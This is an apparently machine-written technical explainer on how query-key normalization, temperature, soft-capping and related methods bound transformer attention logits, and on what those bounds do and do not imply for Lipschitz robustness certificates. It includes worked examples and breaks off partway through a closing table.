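# Bounding attention logits with query-key normalization and temperature: what it does for safety certificates

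## How attention works and what a certificate proves

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. Their central operation, attention, lets each word in a text draw information from other words. A score for each pair of words determines how much information is drawn. The basic formula doesn't limit the size of these scores, but engineers who train large models often do, mostly to make training more stable. They normalize the vectors that enter the score, cap the score itself, or adjust a divisor called the temperature. Unlimited scores also make it harder to prove how far a network's output can move when its input changes. Whether the engineers' methods help with these proofs depends on the details of both the method and the proof.

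### One attention head

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The open model Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, according to Serret (2026) in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*. Attention updates each vector with information from the others. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show why this is needed with the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" were "wide", "it" would mean the road. The vector for "it" therefore needs information from the right earlier word.

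The unit that does this work is the attention head. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value. In the informal description of *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026), the query stands for the information sought at a position, the key is a descriptor to match queries against, and the value is the content that goes into the output. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up). The result is the attention logit, one number per key. The softmax function then turns the logits s₁, …, sₙ into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

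weight of key j = exp(sⱼ / τ) / (exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(sₙ / τ))

The divisor τ is the temperature, and its inverse, g = 1/τ, is the scale. The head outputs the average of the value vectors, using these weights. In a model that generates text from left to right, the head compares each token's query only with the keys of that token and earlier ones.

A small example head has one query, (2, 1), and three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The dot products give logits of 2, 1 and 0. The values are single numbers, 1, 0 and −1.

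| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Value | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Weight at temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.575 |
| Weight at temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.851 |

At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first key's share is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every logit. It raises the first key's share to 87% and moves the output towards that key's value. A head's sharpness is its ability to put most of the weight on one or a few tokens.

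Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the weights in the table, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between logits. The largest logit minus the smallest, here 2, is the logit spread of this query on this input. A logit cap B is a number that no logit can exceed in absolute value on any input, so it limits the spread to 2B.

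The standard transformer sets the temperature to the square root of the number of entries in each query or key vector. Serret explains that if the entries of both vectors are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the number of entries, and dividing the dot product by the square root of that number brings the variance back to 1. For vectors of 64 entries, as in the language model GPT-2 small, the divisor is 8. This scaling controls the size of typical logits under an assumption about the entries, but it does not bound the logits, because doubling every entry of the query and the key quadruples the logit.

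### What a certificate adds to testing

Suppose the input to the small head can vary, changing each logit by up to 0.1 in either direction while the values stay fixed. How large can the output become at temperature 1?

A proof bounds the output for every combination of logits in the allowed set, including those nobody tried. Raising the logit of a key whose value is above the current average raises the average, and so does lowering the logit of a key whose value is below it. The output is therefore largest at logits of 2.1, 0.9 and −0.1, where it reaches 0.630. Testing can miss this maximum. Logits of 2.05, 1 and 0 give 0.589, and logits of 2, 0.95 and 0 give 0.582, so after many such trials a tester might be fairly sure, wrongly, that the output stays below 0.6.

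The number 0.630 is a certificate, meaning a proved bound on an output that holds for every input in a stated set. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) calls a certificate sound if it never underestimates the worst case, and useful only to the extent that it stays close to the worst case. For the small head, 1 is also a sound certificate, since a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value, but it holds for any logits and so gives no information about the effect of the drift.

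The logit spread is easy to confuse with the score width, which measures how far a logit can move over the set of inputs that the certificate covers. In the example, the spread is about 2 and the score width is 0.2. A head can have a large spread and a tiny score width if its logits lie far apart but hardly change with the input.

Testing can systematically miss harmful perturbations. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, that these perturbations are easy for an attacker to compute but rarely arise by chance, so a set of known cases can miss them entirely. They also describe defences that looked strong until someone wrote a better attack. An attack that finds an output of 0.62 shows that the worst case is at least 0.62, but only a proof can give an upper bound.

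Brau and colleagues state the same idea in terms of distance. Their certificate is a radius around an input within which a classifier's answer cannot change. They add that it guarantees a stable answer but not a correct one, so a certified model that is confidently wrong at the input stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A certifiable model is also not necessarily robust. A simple linear classifier permits an exact certificate, but its certified radius is small if its margins are small. A network that is hard to fool, meanwhile, may have no available proof of its robustness.

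### Lipschitz constants

The most common route from a network to a certificate runs through a single number. The Lipschitz constant of a function, in the definition that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use, is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, where the double bars measure length. It is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. The function 3x has the constant 3.

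Dividing a model's margin by the margin's Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee. If a model scores answer A above answer B by a margin of 1, and that margin has a Lipschitz constant of 10, then the input can move by 1/10 = 0.1 before B can overtake A. If 10 is instead the constant of the whole vector of scores, measured in Euclidean length, the theorem in Brau and colleagues requires dividing by a further √2, because one score can fall while the other rises. This reduces the guaranteed distance to about 0.071.

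A Lipschitz constant is global if it holds over all inputs and local if it holds over a stated set. The function f(x) = x² has slope 2x, which grows without bound, so it has no global constant. On the interval from −3 to 3, the slope never exceeds 6 in absolute value, so 6 is a valid local constant. When a query and a key both depend linearly on the input, their dot product is also quadratic, and attention built on it has no global Lipschitz constant.

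*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), proves that the softmax has a global Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, correcting the value of 1 reported in earlier literature. With a temperature τ, the constant becomes 1/(2τ), a result that *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) credits to Nair. Halving the temperature from 1 to 1/2 therefore doubles the constant from 1/2 to 1.

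But a global constant describes the worst case, which for the softmax is a tie between two keys that share all the weight, and the small head is not in that state. At temperature 1, its output can vary over an interval about 0.113 wide when each logit drifts by 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the same drift gives a slightly narrower interval, about 0.104, because the first key already holds most of the weight and has less left to gain. A certificate based on the global constant would not reflect this narrowing.

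For a network that applies one layer after another, the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twelve layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 4,096. Brau and colleagues say such estimates are typically "overly pessimistic", since the input that stretches one layer most is rarely the one that stretches the next layer most. The product has a worse weakness for attention, because if any layer's constant is infinite, the bound is infinite too, no matter how small the other constants are.

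### Replacing a component by an inequality

Multiplying constants gives a crude bound, and following the network exactly takes a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. In practice, this rules out exact verification for networks of any interesting size. Control theorists, who had to reason about machines with parts they could not model precisely, had long before developed a method that lies between these two approaches. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) describes the method, which replaces the troublesome component with an inequality between inputs and outputs that the component is known to always satisfy. Any conclusion that follows from the inequality then holds for the real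 system.

This approach gives looser bounds because the proof also covers every other component that satisfies the same inequality, including some that behave worse than the real one. The proof is valid only if the inequality always holds. Fazlyab and colleagues built LipSDP on this idea. *ECLipsE* (2024), which presents a later and faster related method, mentions a published counterexample concerning LipSDP and uses only the version that treats each neuron separately.

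The simplest useful inequality concerns a function φ of one number whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. ReLU is one such function, and so is tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, as *LipKernel* (2024) notes. Take any two inputs, and write Δu for the difference between them and Δy for the difference between the outputs. The ratio Δy/Δu lies between 0 and 1, so the product of Δy/Δu and (1 − Δy/Δu) cannot be negative. Multiplying by Δu², which is positive, gives

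Δy (Δu − Δy) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that a component's inputs and outputs always satisfy. For example, if a ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2, its output goes from 0 to 2, so Δu = 3, Δy = 2, and Δy(Δu − Δy) = 2 × (3 − 2) = 2, which is not negative.

Why go to this trouble when φ already has the Lipschitz constant 1? Consider a tiny network that computes z = x − φ(x). The general rule for sums, which Luo and colleagues prove, adds the constants of the two terms and gives 1 + 1 = 2. The quadratic constraint does better. With Δx in the role of Δu it says that Δx Δy ≥ Δy², and therefore

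Δz² = Δx² − 2 Δx Δy + Δy² ≤ Δx² − Δy² ≤ Δx².

The constant is at most 1, half the bound from the sum rule, and it equals 1 for ReLU. The constraint includes the fact that φ moves in the same direction as its input, which the constant alone does not.

If the slope can be as large as some number β instead of 1, the constraint becomes Δy (β Δu − Δy) ≥ 0. As β grows without limit, this inequality divided by β tends to Δy Δu ≥ 0, which still forbids the output from moving against the input but lets it move by any amount, so it cannot bound the size of the output. The definition in Fazlyab and colleagues therefore requires β to be finite. *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) uses an inequality for a component whose output is at most β times as large as its input, and this also requires a finite β because β² is one of its coefficients.

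The softmax passes this test. Fazlyab and colleagues give a constraint of the same form for it with β = 1, and the sharper constant of 1/2 allows a tighter constraint. The problem arises one step earlier, in the product of query and key that produces the logits.

### The same range for training and for proof

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks in sequence, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Residual connections add the heads' output, and then the feed-forward network's output, to each token's vector instead of replacing it. The resulting running sum is called the residual stream, and every later block takes its input from it. Pre-normalization shifts and rescales a token's vector to a standard size just before it enters the attention or feed-forward part. Each head then multiplies the normalized vector by its learned matrices, so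 the lengths of queries and keys still depend on how large those matrices became during training.

Large logits cause problems in training as well as in proofs. Jurafsky and Martin give numerical problems and the loss of gradients, the slopes that training follows, as the reasons for dividing by the square root of the vector dimension. In the small head at temperature 1, a weight p changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.22 for the first key. With logits of 20, 0 and 0, the rate falls to about 4 billionths, so training can hardly correct the head.

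Training recipes keep the logits in range to stop training from stalling or diverging, and someone who wants to certify the model would like to use the same range in a proof. But according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images, and transformers with Lipschitz guarantees have so far served training stability better than certification. One obstacle is that a range limits how far apart the logits can lie, whereas a certificate depends on how far each logit can move when the input changes. For the small head above, the range was 2, but the certificate of 0.630 rested on the limit on movement, which was 0.2. A training recipe helps with certification only if it yields a finite limit on that movement, and one small enough to give a useful certificate.

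## Ways to keep attention logits in range

The dot product of a query q and a key k equals the length of q times the length of k times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so at temperature τ

|logit| ≤ ‖q‖ ‖k‖ / τ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an attention logit can become large only if the query or key vector is long or the temperature is low. Most logit caps rely on this fact. Engineers fix the lengths of the vectors, restrict the matrices that produce them, or squash the logit after the dot product. A proof can rely on such a measure if it is part of the formula that the network evaluates on every input. A training rule that reacts to the logits of the current batch is not enough, because it guarantees nothing about inputs outside that batch.

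### Normalizing queries and keys

Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, introduced QK normalization to improve translation between languages with little training data. They were worried about heads that ignore all but one token. In their example, three logits of 760, 752 and 750 differ by about 1%, yet the first key receives 99.96% of the weight, exactly as it would with logits of 12, 4 and 2. Their method divides each query and each key by its own length before taking the dot product, then multiplies the result by a trainable scale g:

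logit = g × (q / ‖q‖) · (k / ‖k‖)

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the logit lies between −g and g and the logit cap is g. For the small head with query (2, 1) and keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), the cosines are 0.894, 0.447 and 0. Multiplying the query by 100 would multiply the ordinary logits by 100 but leave these cosines unchanged.

Cosines alone are too close together for the softmax to concentrate on one token. With g = 1, the small head gives its keys 49%, 31% and 20% of the weight. Henry and colleagues therefore initialize g to log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of training sequence length. For their English–Vietnamese data, L is 72, so g starts at about 12.3. At that scale, the first key of the small head would get 99.6% of the weight.

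Many later recipes divide each query and key by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries instead of its length. A vector with h entries then has length √h instead of 1. The dot product of two such vectors is at most h, and the usual division by √h caps the logit at √h, which is 8 for heads with 64 entries and about 11.3 for heads with 128. Unit-length vectors with g = √h give the same result. *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2024) uses layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. The vectors again have length √h before any learned gain, so the cap is the same.

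Two details of real implementations leave this cap intact. To avoid dividing by zero, the normalization described in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), a study of failures in low-precision training, adds 10⁻⁶ to the mean square before taking the root, which makes the vectors slightly shorter than √h. The implementation then applies rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key without changing their lengths.

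The division by √h matters much more. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a language model with 430 million parameters and heads of 64 entries. The paper's formula for ordinary attention divides by √h, but its formula for normalized attention drops the divisor and multiplies by a learned gain that starts at 1. Taken literally, the second formula starts with a cap of 64, whereas with the divisor the cap would start at 8. Anyone who wants to certify such a model has to take the constant from the code that runs it.

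### A learned gain moves the cap

Henry and colleagues choose only the starting value of g. Training then adjusts it, and the formula sets no upper limit. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) describes a version of QK normalization with learned scaling on both queries and keys. With a gain a on the queries and a gain b on the keys, the cap is √h × a × b. If each gain grows from 1 to 3, the cap for heads of 64 entries rises from 8 to 72. Some normalization layers learn a separate gain for every entry, and the largest product of a query gain and its matching key gain then replaces a × b. If the layer also adds a learned shift, the bound has to include the length of the shift.

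The gains are fixed once training ends, so a certificate for the finished model can use them to cap the logits on every input, although the cap may be much larger than the recipe's starting value suggests. The certificate no longer applies after fine-tuning, which can change the gains. A cap that holds for every model the recipe could produce requires a constant gain or a ceiling on the gain throughout training.

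### Temperature

A fixed temperature rescales attention logits but does not bound them. Rybakov and colleagues test a softmax "temperature" of 0.5, but they multiply the logits by it, which is equivalent to dividing them by a temperature of 2. A logit of 10 becomes 5, and a logit of 1,000 becomes 500. Training can cancel this scaling entirely by doubling every entry of the query matrix.

Once query and key lengths are bounded, the temperature sets the cap on the logits. If no query or key is longer than 8, a temperature of 8 gives a cap of 8 and a temperature of 4 gives a cap of 16. In a head with unit-length queries and keys, the cap depends only on the temperature 1/g.

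### Soft-capping

Soft-capping leaves the queries and keys alone and changes the logit itself. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, replaces each logit s with

B × tanh(s / B),

where B is 50 in every attention layer. The team also applies the formula with B = 30 to the final scores, from which the model chooses the next token. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the new logit stays between −B and B, so the logit spread in the attention layers is at most 100. B is a constant that the designers choose, so training cannot move it.

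| Logit before the cap | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit after the cap (B = 50) | 2.00 | 9.87 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 50.0 |

Small logits barely change, while large ones are compressed toward 50. The keys stay in the same order because tanh is an increasing function, but two keys with logits of 100 and 500 end up only 1.8 apart.

Soft-capping does not limit the lengths of the queries and keys. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, object that the dot products can still grow excessively before the cap applies. The cap still bounds the logits that enter the softmax, but this growth matters for low-precision arithmetic and for how fast a logit can change.

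Rybakov and colleagues combine the two methods by normalizing queries and keys and then soft-capping the logits at 50. Their heads have 64 entries, so without learned gains the normalized logits cannot exceed 8, and the soft-cap would barely change them, turning 8 into 7.93. The cap helps a proof when the normalization includes learned gains, because it keeps the logits from exceeding 50 however large the gains become. In their tests, the combination trained stably at a learning rate 1.5 times as high as normalization alone allowed, which suggests that the logits had grown well past 8.

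A proof can use the soft-cap only if the program that serves the model applies it. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (Emadi, 2026) explains that fast attention code such as FlashAttention saves memory by never building the full table of logits. It computes logits and weights in one fused operation, so the tanh has to go inside that operation. If a serving library runs a kernel without the tanh, the deployed function has no cap of 50, and a certificate that assumes one applies to a different function. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, since logits of 10 and 8 differ by 2 without the cap and by 1.94 with it. A check on inputs that produce raw logits above 50 would reveal it.

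### Limits on the weight matrices

Let W_Q and W_K be the learned matrices that produce a head's queries and keys. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If no token vector that enters the head is longer than R, then

|logit| ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ R² / √h.

Pre-normalization supplies R by giving a token vector with d entries a length of about √d, before any learned gain in the normalization layer is applied. A transformer with pre-normalization therefore has a finite logit cap on every input, even without QK normalization or soft-capping, and anyone with the weights can compute the cap.

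The problem with this bound is its size. Emadi uses a tighter form, with the norm of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ in place of the product of the two norms, and reports this norm for several open models. For GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600 and h is 64, so the norm is multiplied by d/√h = 200. The norm averages 83 across layers, which gives a bound of about 16,600. For Llama-2-70B, the multiplier is 724 and the average norm is 584, so the bound is about 423,000. QK normalization with gains of 1 would cap the logits in the same Llama heads at 11.3.

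These figures indicate the scale, but a strict proof cannot use them as they stand, for the following reasons:

- **Rotary embeddings** rotate queries and keys between the two matrices, so the norm of W_Q W_Kᵀ no longer covers the computation. Suppose that a head's queries always lie along one axis and its keys along a perpendicular axis, each with length up to 3. All dot products are 0, and so is the norm of the product. After a relative rotation of 90°, the dot products reach 9. Emadi checked that rotations do not raise the norm in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, and calls a formal proof an open problem.
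- **The heads of a layer** enter Emadi's algorithm together, which amounts to adding up their product matrices. Two heads with opposite matrices would cancel in the sum, although each could produce large logits.
- **Power iteration**, the method that estimates the norm, approaches the true value from below.

The product ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ for the whole layer avoids the first two problems, because rotation does not change lengths and no head's matrix has a larger norm than the full matrix that contains it. Computing the product still requires a numerical method that never underestimates the norms. If the model adds constant vectors (biases) to its queries and keys, the bound must also include the lengths of those biases.

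Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, control the norms directly with a method they call σReparam. They replace every weight matrix W with

γ × W / ‖W‖,

where γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has a spectral norm of exactly |γ|. With a gain a for the query matrix and b for the key matrix, the cap becomes a × b × R² / √h (Zhai and colleagues write attention without the divisor, which removes the √h). For pre-normalized vectors of 4,096 entries, heads of 128 entries and gains of 1, this is 362, far below the caps of the unmodified models above but well above 11.3.

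Like the scale g in QK normalization, γ can grow during training. Zhai and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the older method of spectral normalization fixes the norm at a constant, which restricts the functions the network can represent. σReparam leaves this range of functions unchanged and alters only the course of training. The cap therefore depends on the final gains. It also depends on R. The recipe that Zhai and colleagues use for image classification removes pre-normalization, so R depends on what the earlier layers can produce, and a proof has to bound it layer by layer.

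A theorem in the same paper uses these norms to give a lower bound on the entropy of the softmax weights, which measures how evenly a query spreads its attention. The entropy is 0 if one token receives all the attention and, for two tokens, 0.69 if they share it equally. The bound depends on σ, the norm of the query-key matrix product multiplied by the norm of XXᵀ, where X is the table of token vectors. For two tokens, the bound is 0.49 at σ = 1 but only about 0.00001 at σ = 10. Zhai and colleagues show that some inputs and weights reach the bound exactly, so it cannot be tightened.

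### QK-Clip and the limits of observation

Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a rule that watches the logits and shrinks the weights when they grow too large. Bai and colleagues had found that attention logits passed 1,000 in a smaller model trained with Muon, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) that they wanted to use. They could not use QK normalization because Kimi K2 has multi-head latent attention, a design that stores compressed keys and never fully reconstructs them when the model generates text. Their rule, QK-Clip, works as follows for an ordinary head, in the version that Anson and Aitchison restate:

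1. While the model processes a training batch, record the head's largest logit, S.
2. Update the weights with the optimizer as usual.
3. If S is greater than 100, compute c = 100 / S and multiply the query matrix and the key matrix by √c each.
4. Otherwise, leave the head unchanged.

If S is 400, c is 0.25 and QK-Clip halves both matrices. The dot products shrink to a quarter, so the pair of tokens that produced 400 would produce about 100 if nothing else in the network had changed. In latent attention, a logit is the sum of two dot products, one of which carries the position. QK-Clip shrinks both products by the factor c. In the first, it multiplies both vectors by √c. In the second, it multiplies only the query part by c, because all heads share the key part and changing it would also affect heads with normal logits.

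QK-Clip's threshold of 100 does not cap the logits. QK-Clip changes the weights after the batch has passed through the network, so the logit of 400 has already entered a softmax. The finished model also has no operation that limits logits to 100. In addition, S is the largest signed logit, not the largest in absolute value, so a head whose logits range from −1,000 to 90 never triggers the rule even though its logit spread is 1,090.

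The main gap in QK-Clip is that it doesn't bound logits on inputs that no training batch contained. Suppose token vectors have two entries and length 10, and a head computes the logit of tokens x and y as x₁y₁ + 20x₂y₂. If every token in training points along the first axis, the largest logit is 100 and QK-Clip does nothing. But a token that points along the second axis has a logit of 2,000 with itself, and a certificate has to cover such tokens too.

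Bai and colleagues report that 12.7% of Kimi K2's heads triggered the rule at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head's largest logit fell below 100 and the rule had no further effect. This is good evidence about text that resembles the training data, over a run of 15.5 trillion tokens. A cap that holds for all inputs would have to come from the norms of the final matrices. In an appendix, they use the inequality above, which involves the norms of both matrices and the lengths of both token vectors, to explain why logits explode, but QK-Clip never computes the matrix norms.

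A threshold of 100 is also far below the largest logits in some trained models. According to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reaches a logit of about 4,800, and 26 to 28 of its heads exceed 100. These are attention-sink heads, which put much of their weight on a few fixed tokens. Their large logits come from the query and key biases. Clipping at 100 would rescale heads whose logits are large by design, so the paper's version of the rule sets a separate threshold for each head, at 1.1 times the largest logit seen in the first 10 training steps. That threshold is based on only 10 steps of data. The measured 4,800 is still useful in a proof, because any assumed cap below it is false for this model.

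Clipping can guarantee a bound on attention logits if the network applies it to every input. In one version from *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, the program multiplies the longest query length by the longest key length for the current input and divides by √h. If the result exceeds the threshold, it scales every query and every key by √(threshold / result) before computing any logits. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no logit can then exceed the threshold in absolute value. The same paper also describes a monitor that turns on QK normalization during training when a measurement crosses a threshold. The monitor takes measurements only at scheduled evaluations. In one run it first triggered at step 700, on a reading of 278, and nothing had capped the logits since the previous reading, which was below the threshold.

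Anson and Aitchison instead limit how much the logits change from one training step to the next. Their method, QuacK, sets the learning rate of the query matrix in inverse proportion to the norm of the key matrix, and vice versa. They prove that, for token vectors of length 1, the worst-case change in a logit per step then has a bound that does not depend on the size of the weights. This bound assumes a fixed input, but a certificate needs to bound the change in a logit when the input moves and the weights stay fixed. QuacK also does not cap the logits, since many small steps can add up to a large logit.

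### Probable bounds and worst-case bounds

The worst-case bound from the weights assumes a token vector that points exactly in the direction the matrices stretch most. Emadi wants to keep logits within the range of an 8-bit number format that stops at ±448, and scaling them to fit a bound of 423,000 would leave nearly all of that range unused. He therefore estimates how large the logits are likely to become if token vectors point in uniformly random directions.

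Such a vector rarely comes close to the worst case. A head of Llama-2-70B reads only 128 of the 8,192 dimensions of a token vector, so a random vector has on average only 1.6% of its squared length where the head can use it. Emadi's proof first bounds the chance that some key in the text has much more than its share. For keys within that limit, it then bounds the chance that a random query lines up with one of them, and finally it adds up the chances over all pairs of tokens and all heads. The result is a fraction α of the worst-case bound:

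α = (√(2ch) / d) × √(ln(4NL² / δ))

Here N is the number of heads in the model, L the number of tokens and δ the accepted probability that any logit exceeds the reduced bound. The constant c, between 2 and 3 for the models Emadi tested, sets how far keys may exceed their average share. For Llama-2-70B with 5,120 heads, 1,024 tokens and δ of one in a million, α is 0.018, which reduces the bound for the average layer from 423,000 to about 7,600. Longer texts barely increase α because L enters through a logarithm. For Mistral-7B, α rises only from 0.035 at 1,024 tokens to 0.041 at 131,072.

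The probability in this theorem is over random vectors, but a certificate has to hold for inputs that someone chose on purpose, so no value of δ makes the theorem a certificate. Even for random inputs, a failure probability of one in a million applies to a single text, so over a million texts the theorem no longer rules out a logit above the bound.

Real token vectors are not random either. Using 718 tokens of ordinary text, Emadi measured how much of the vectors' squared length falls in the dimensions that Mistral-7B's key matrices act on. This share was 3.74 times the random expectation in the first layer and about 1.4 times in the last, with a median of 1.54. He concludes that the theorem should serve as a rule for choosing α, not as a guarantee for every input distribution. He also argues that the rule is conservative in practice, because a large logit requires the query and the key to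 line up at the same time. On Llama-2-13B, an α derived from observed logits was 65 times smaller than the one he had used.

Emadi's measurements on Mistral-7B are less reassuring. He scales the logits so that the reduced bound corresponds to 358.4, or 80% of the format's limit of 448. After he loaded the pretrained model, the largest scaled logits were 370 for 1,024 tokens, 410 for 4,096 and 440 for 8,192. With the settings he gives for his experiments, all three exceed the reduced bound, which should happen with a probability of at most one in a million according to the theorem. Only the 20% safety margin prevented an overflow. The logits could have exceeded the bound because the tokens tend to point in certain directions or because the norm estimate was too low.

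In the ICML 2026 lay summary of *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, Emadi writes that the scaled result is "guaranteed to fit in the 8-bit range". That is true for the full worst-case bound, subject to the conditions on rotations, heads and norm estimates above, but his experiments multiply the bound by 0.08 or less. For long, steady training runs, he recommends setting α from the 99.99th percentile of the logits observed over about 100 steps instead of using the theorem, because the cautious setting used so little of the number format that the model's test accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. He states that the probabilistic guarantee no longer applies to this version. An engineer can accept that, since an overflow means restarting the run, but a proof about all inputs has to use the full worst-case bound.

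In the table, h is the number of entries in a query or key, R is the largest length of a token vector entering the head, and a and b are positive learned gains.

| Method | Logit cap | What sets the cap | Does it hold on every input by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization only | ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ R² / √h, often in the thousands or far higher | Trained weights | Yes, if R includes the gains of the normalization layer |
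| QK normalization, unit length | g | Learned scale | Yes, for the finished model; the cap moves during training |
| QK normalization, RMS, with division by √h | √h × a × b (8 for h = 64 and 11.3 for h = 128 at gains of 1) | Head size and learned gains | Yes, for the finished model; the cap moves during training |
| Fixed temperature τ | None by itself; with length limits, longest query × longest key / τ | Designer's choice of τ | Only if something else limits the lengths |
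| Soft-capping | B (50 in Gemma 2's attention layers) | Designer's constant | Yes, if the deployed code applies it |
| σReparam | a × b × R² / √h | Learned gains | Only if R has a limit |
| QK-Clip | None; the rule reacts to logits above 100 | Logits observed in training batches | No |
| Clipping by query and key length on every input | The threshold | Designer's constant | Yes, while the step is active |
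| QuacK | None | Learning rates, which limit the change per training step | No |
| Rank-aware bound | α times the worst-case bound | Trained weights and the assumption of random directions | No, it holds with high probability for random vectors |

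## Why a bounded logit range does not by itself bound sensitivity

Capping the logits does not by itself make an attention head Lipschitz. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which limits how fast the attention weights change with the logits, but a cap does not limit how fast the logits change with the tokens. For example, sin(1000x) always stays between −1 and 1, yet its slope reaches 1,000.

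A logit within a cap can still be sensitive to small changes in the key. For example, the query (100, 0) and the key (0, 100) have a logit of 0, which is inside any cap, but moving the key by 0.01, to (0.01, 100), raises the logit to 1. In general, a change Δk in the key changes the logit by q · Δk, which can be as large as ‖q‖ ‖Δk‖. A cap on the dot product does not limit ‖q‖, because perpendicular vectors have a dot product of 0 whatever their lengths.

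Bounding the logits also does not bound the values, so a small change in the attention weights can still cause a large change in the output. If 0.01 of the attention weight moves from a token with value −1,000 to one with value 1,000, the output rises by 20.

### A three-token counterexample

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that ordinary dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the logit between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ be a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is the query weight times the key weight, and let each token also serve as its own value. Output i is then an average of the tokens. When xᵢ moves, output i changes at the rate

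a × Var + pᵢᵢ + a xᵢ pᵢᵢ (xᵢ − mean).

Here pᵢᵢ is the attention weight that token i gives itself, and the mean and the variance Var are computed with token i's attention weights. The term a × Var comes from xᵢ as query, pᵢᵢ from xᵢ as value, and the last term from xᵢ as key.

At xᵢ = 0, every logit of token i is 0, so all n tokens get the weight 1/n. The last term vanishes, and the rate is

a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/n.

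With a = 1 and the tokens 0, M and −M, the variance is 2M²/3. The rate is 66.7 + 0.3 = 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100. It grows without limit as M increases, so no finite constant bounds it for all inputs.

The logits remain small while this happens. With M = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 gives logits of about 0, 1 and −1 and moves the output from 0 to 57.5, which is 5,750 times as far as the input moved.

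Kim and colleagues show that adding a bias to each query does not rule out queries equal to 0, because if the query matrix has full rank, some other token makes the query plus its bias equal to 0. They also repeatedly adjusted the input tokens of a trained head to increase its sensitivity, and the sensitivity kept growing.

Large logits do not imply high sensitivity either. In an appendix to *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out that a bias on the keys adds the same amount to every logit of a query, which the softmax cancels. In a head without rotary embeddings, such a bias could add 5,000 to every logit of a query without changing the output.

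### What soft-capping and QK normalization change

The counterexample still holds with soft-capping. The function B × tanh(s / B) has slope 1 at s = 0 for every B, and all the logits in the example are 0, so the capped logits start to move at the same speed as the uncapped ones. The rate is 67 for M = 10 whether B is 50 or 0.5. Soft-capping does slow large logits: at a raw logit of 500 with B = 50, the slope of the cap is about 8 billionths. But the head is most sensitive where its logits are close together, and the cap has almost no effect there if they are also close to 0.

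QK normalization does change the example. Suppose that the head divides each query and each key by its length, or by a norm floor r if the length is smaller than r. The keys of M and −M become 1 and −1, however large M is, so M no longer affects the logits. It still affects the values. The rate at xᵢ = 0 becomes

2gM / (3r) + 1/3,

where g is the scale. The growth in M is now linear instead of quadratic, but the rate contains a new factor, 1/r. A query shorter than the floor is multiplied by 1/r, and so is any change in it.

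| Head | Logit cap | Rate at xᵢ = 0, M = 10 | Rate at xᵢ = 0, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | None | 67 | 6,667 |
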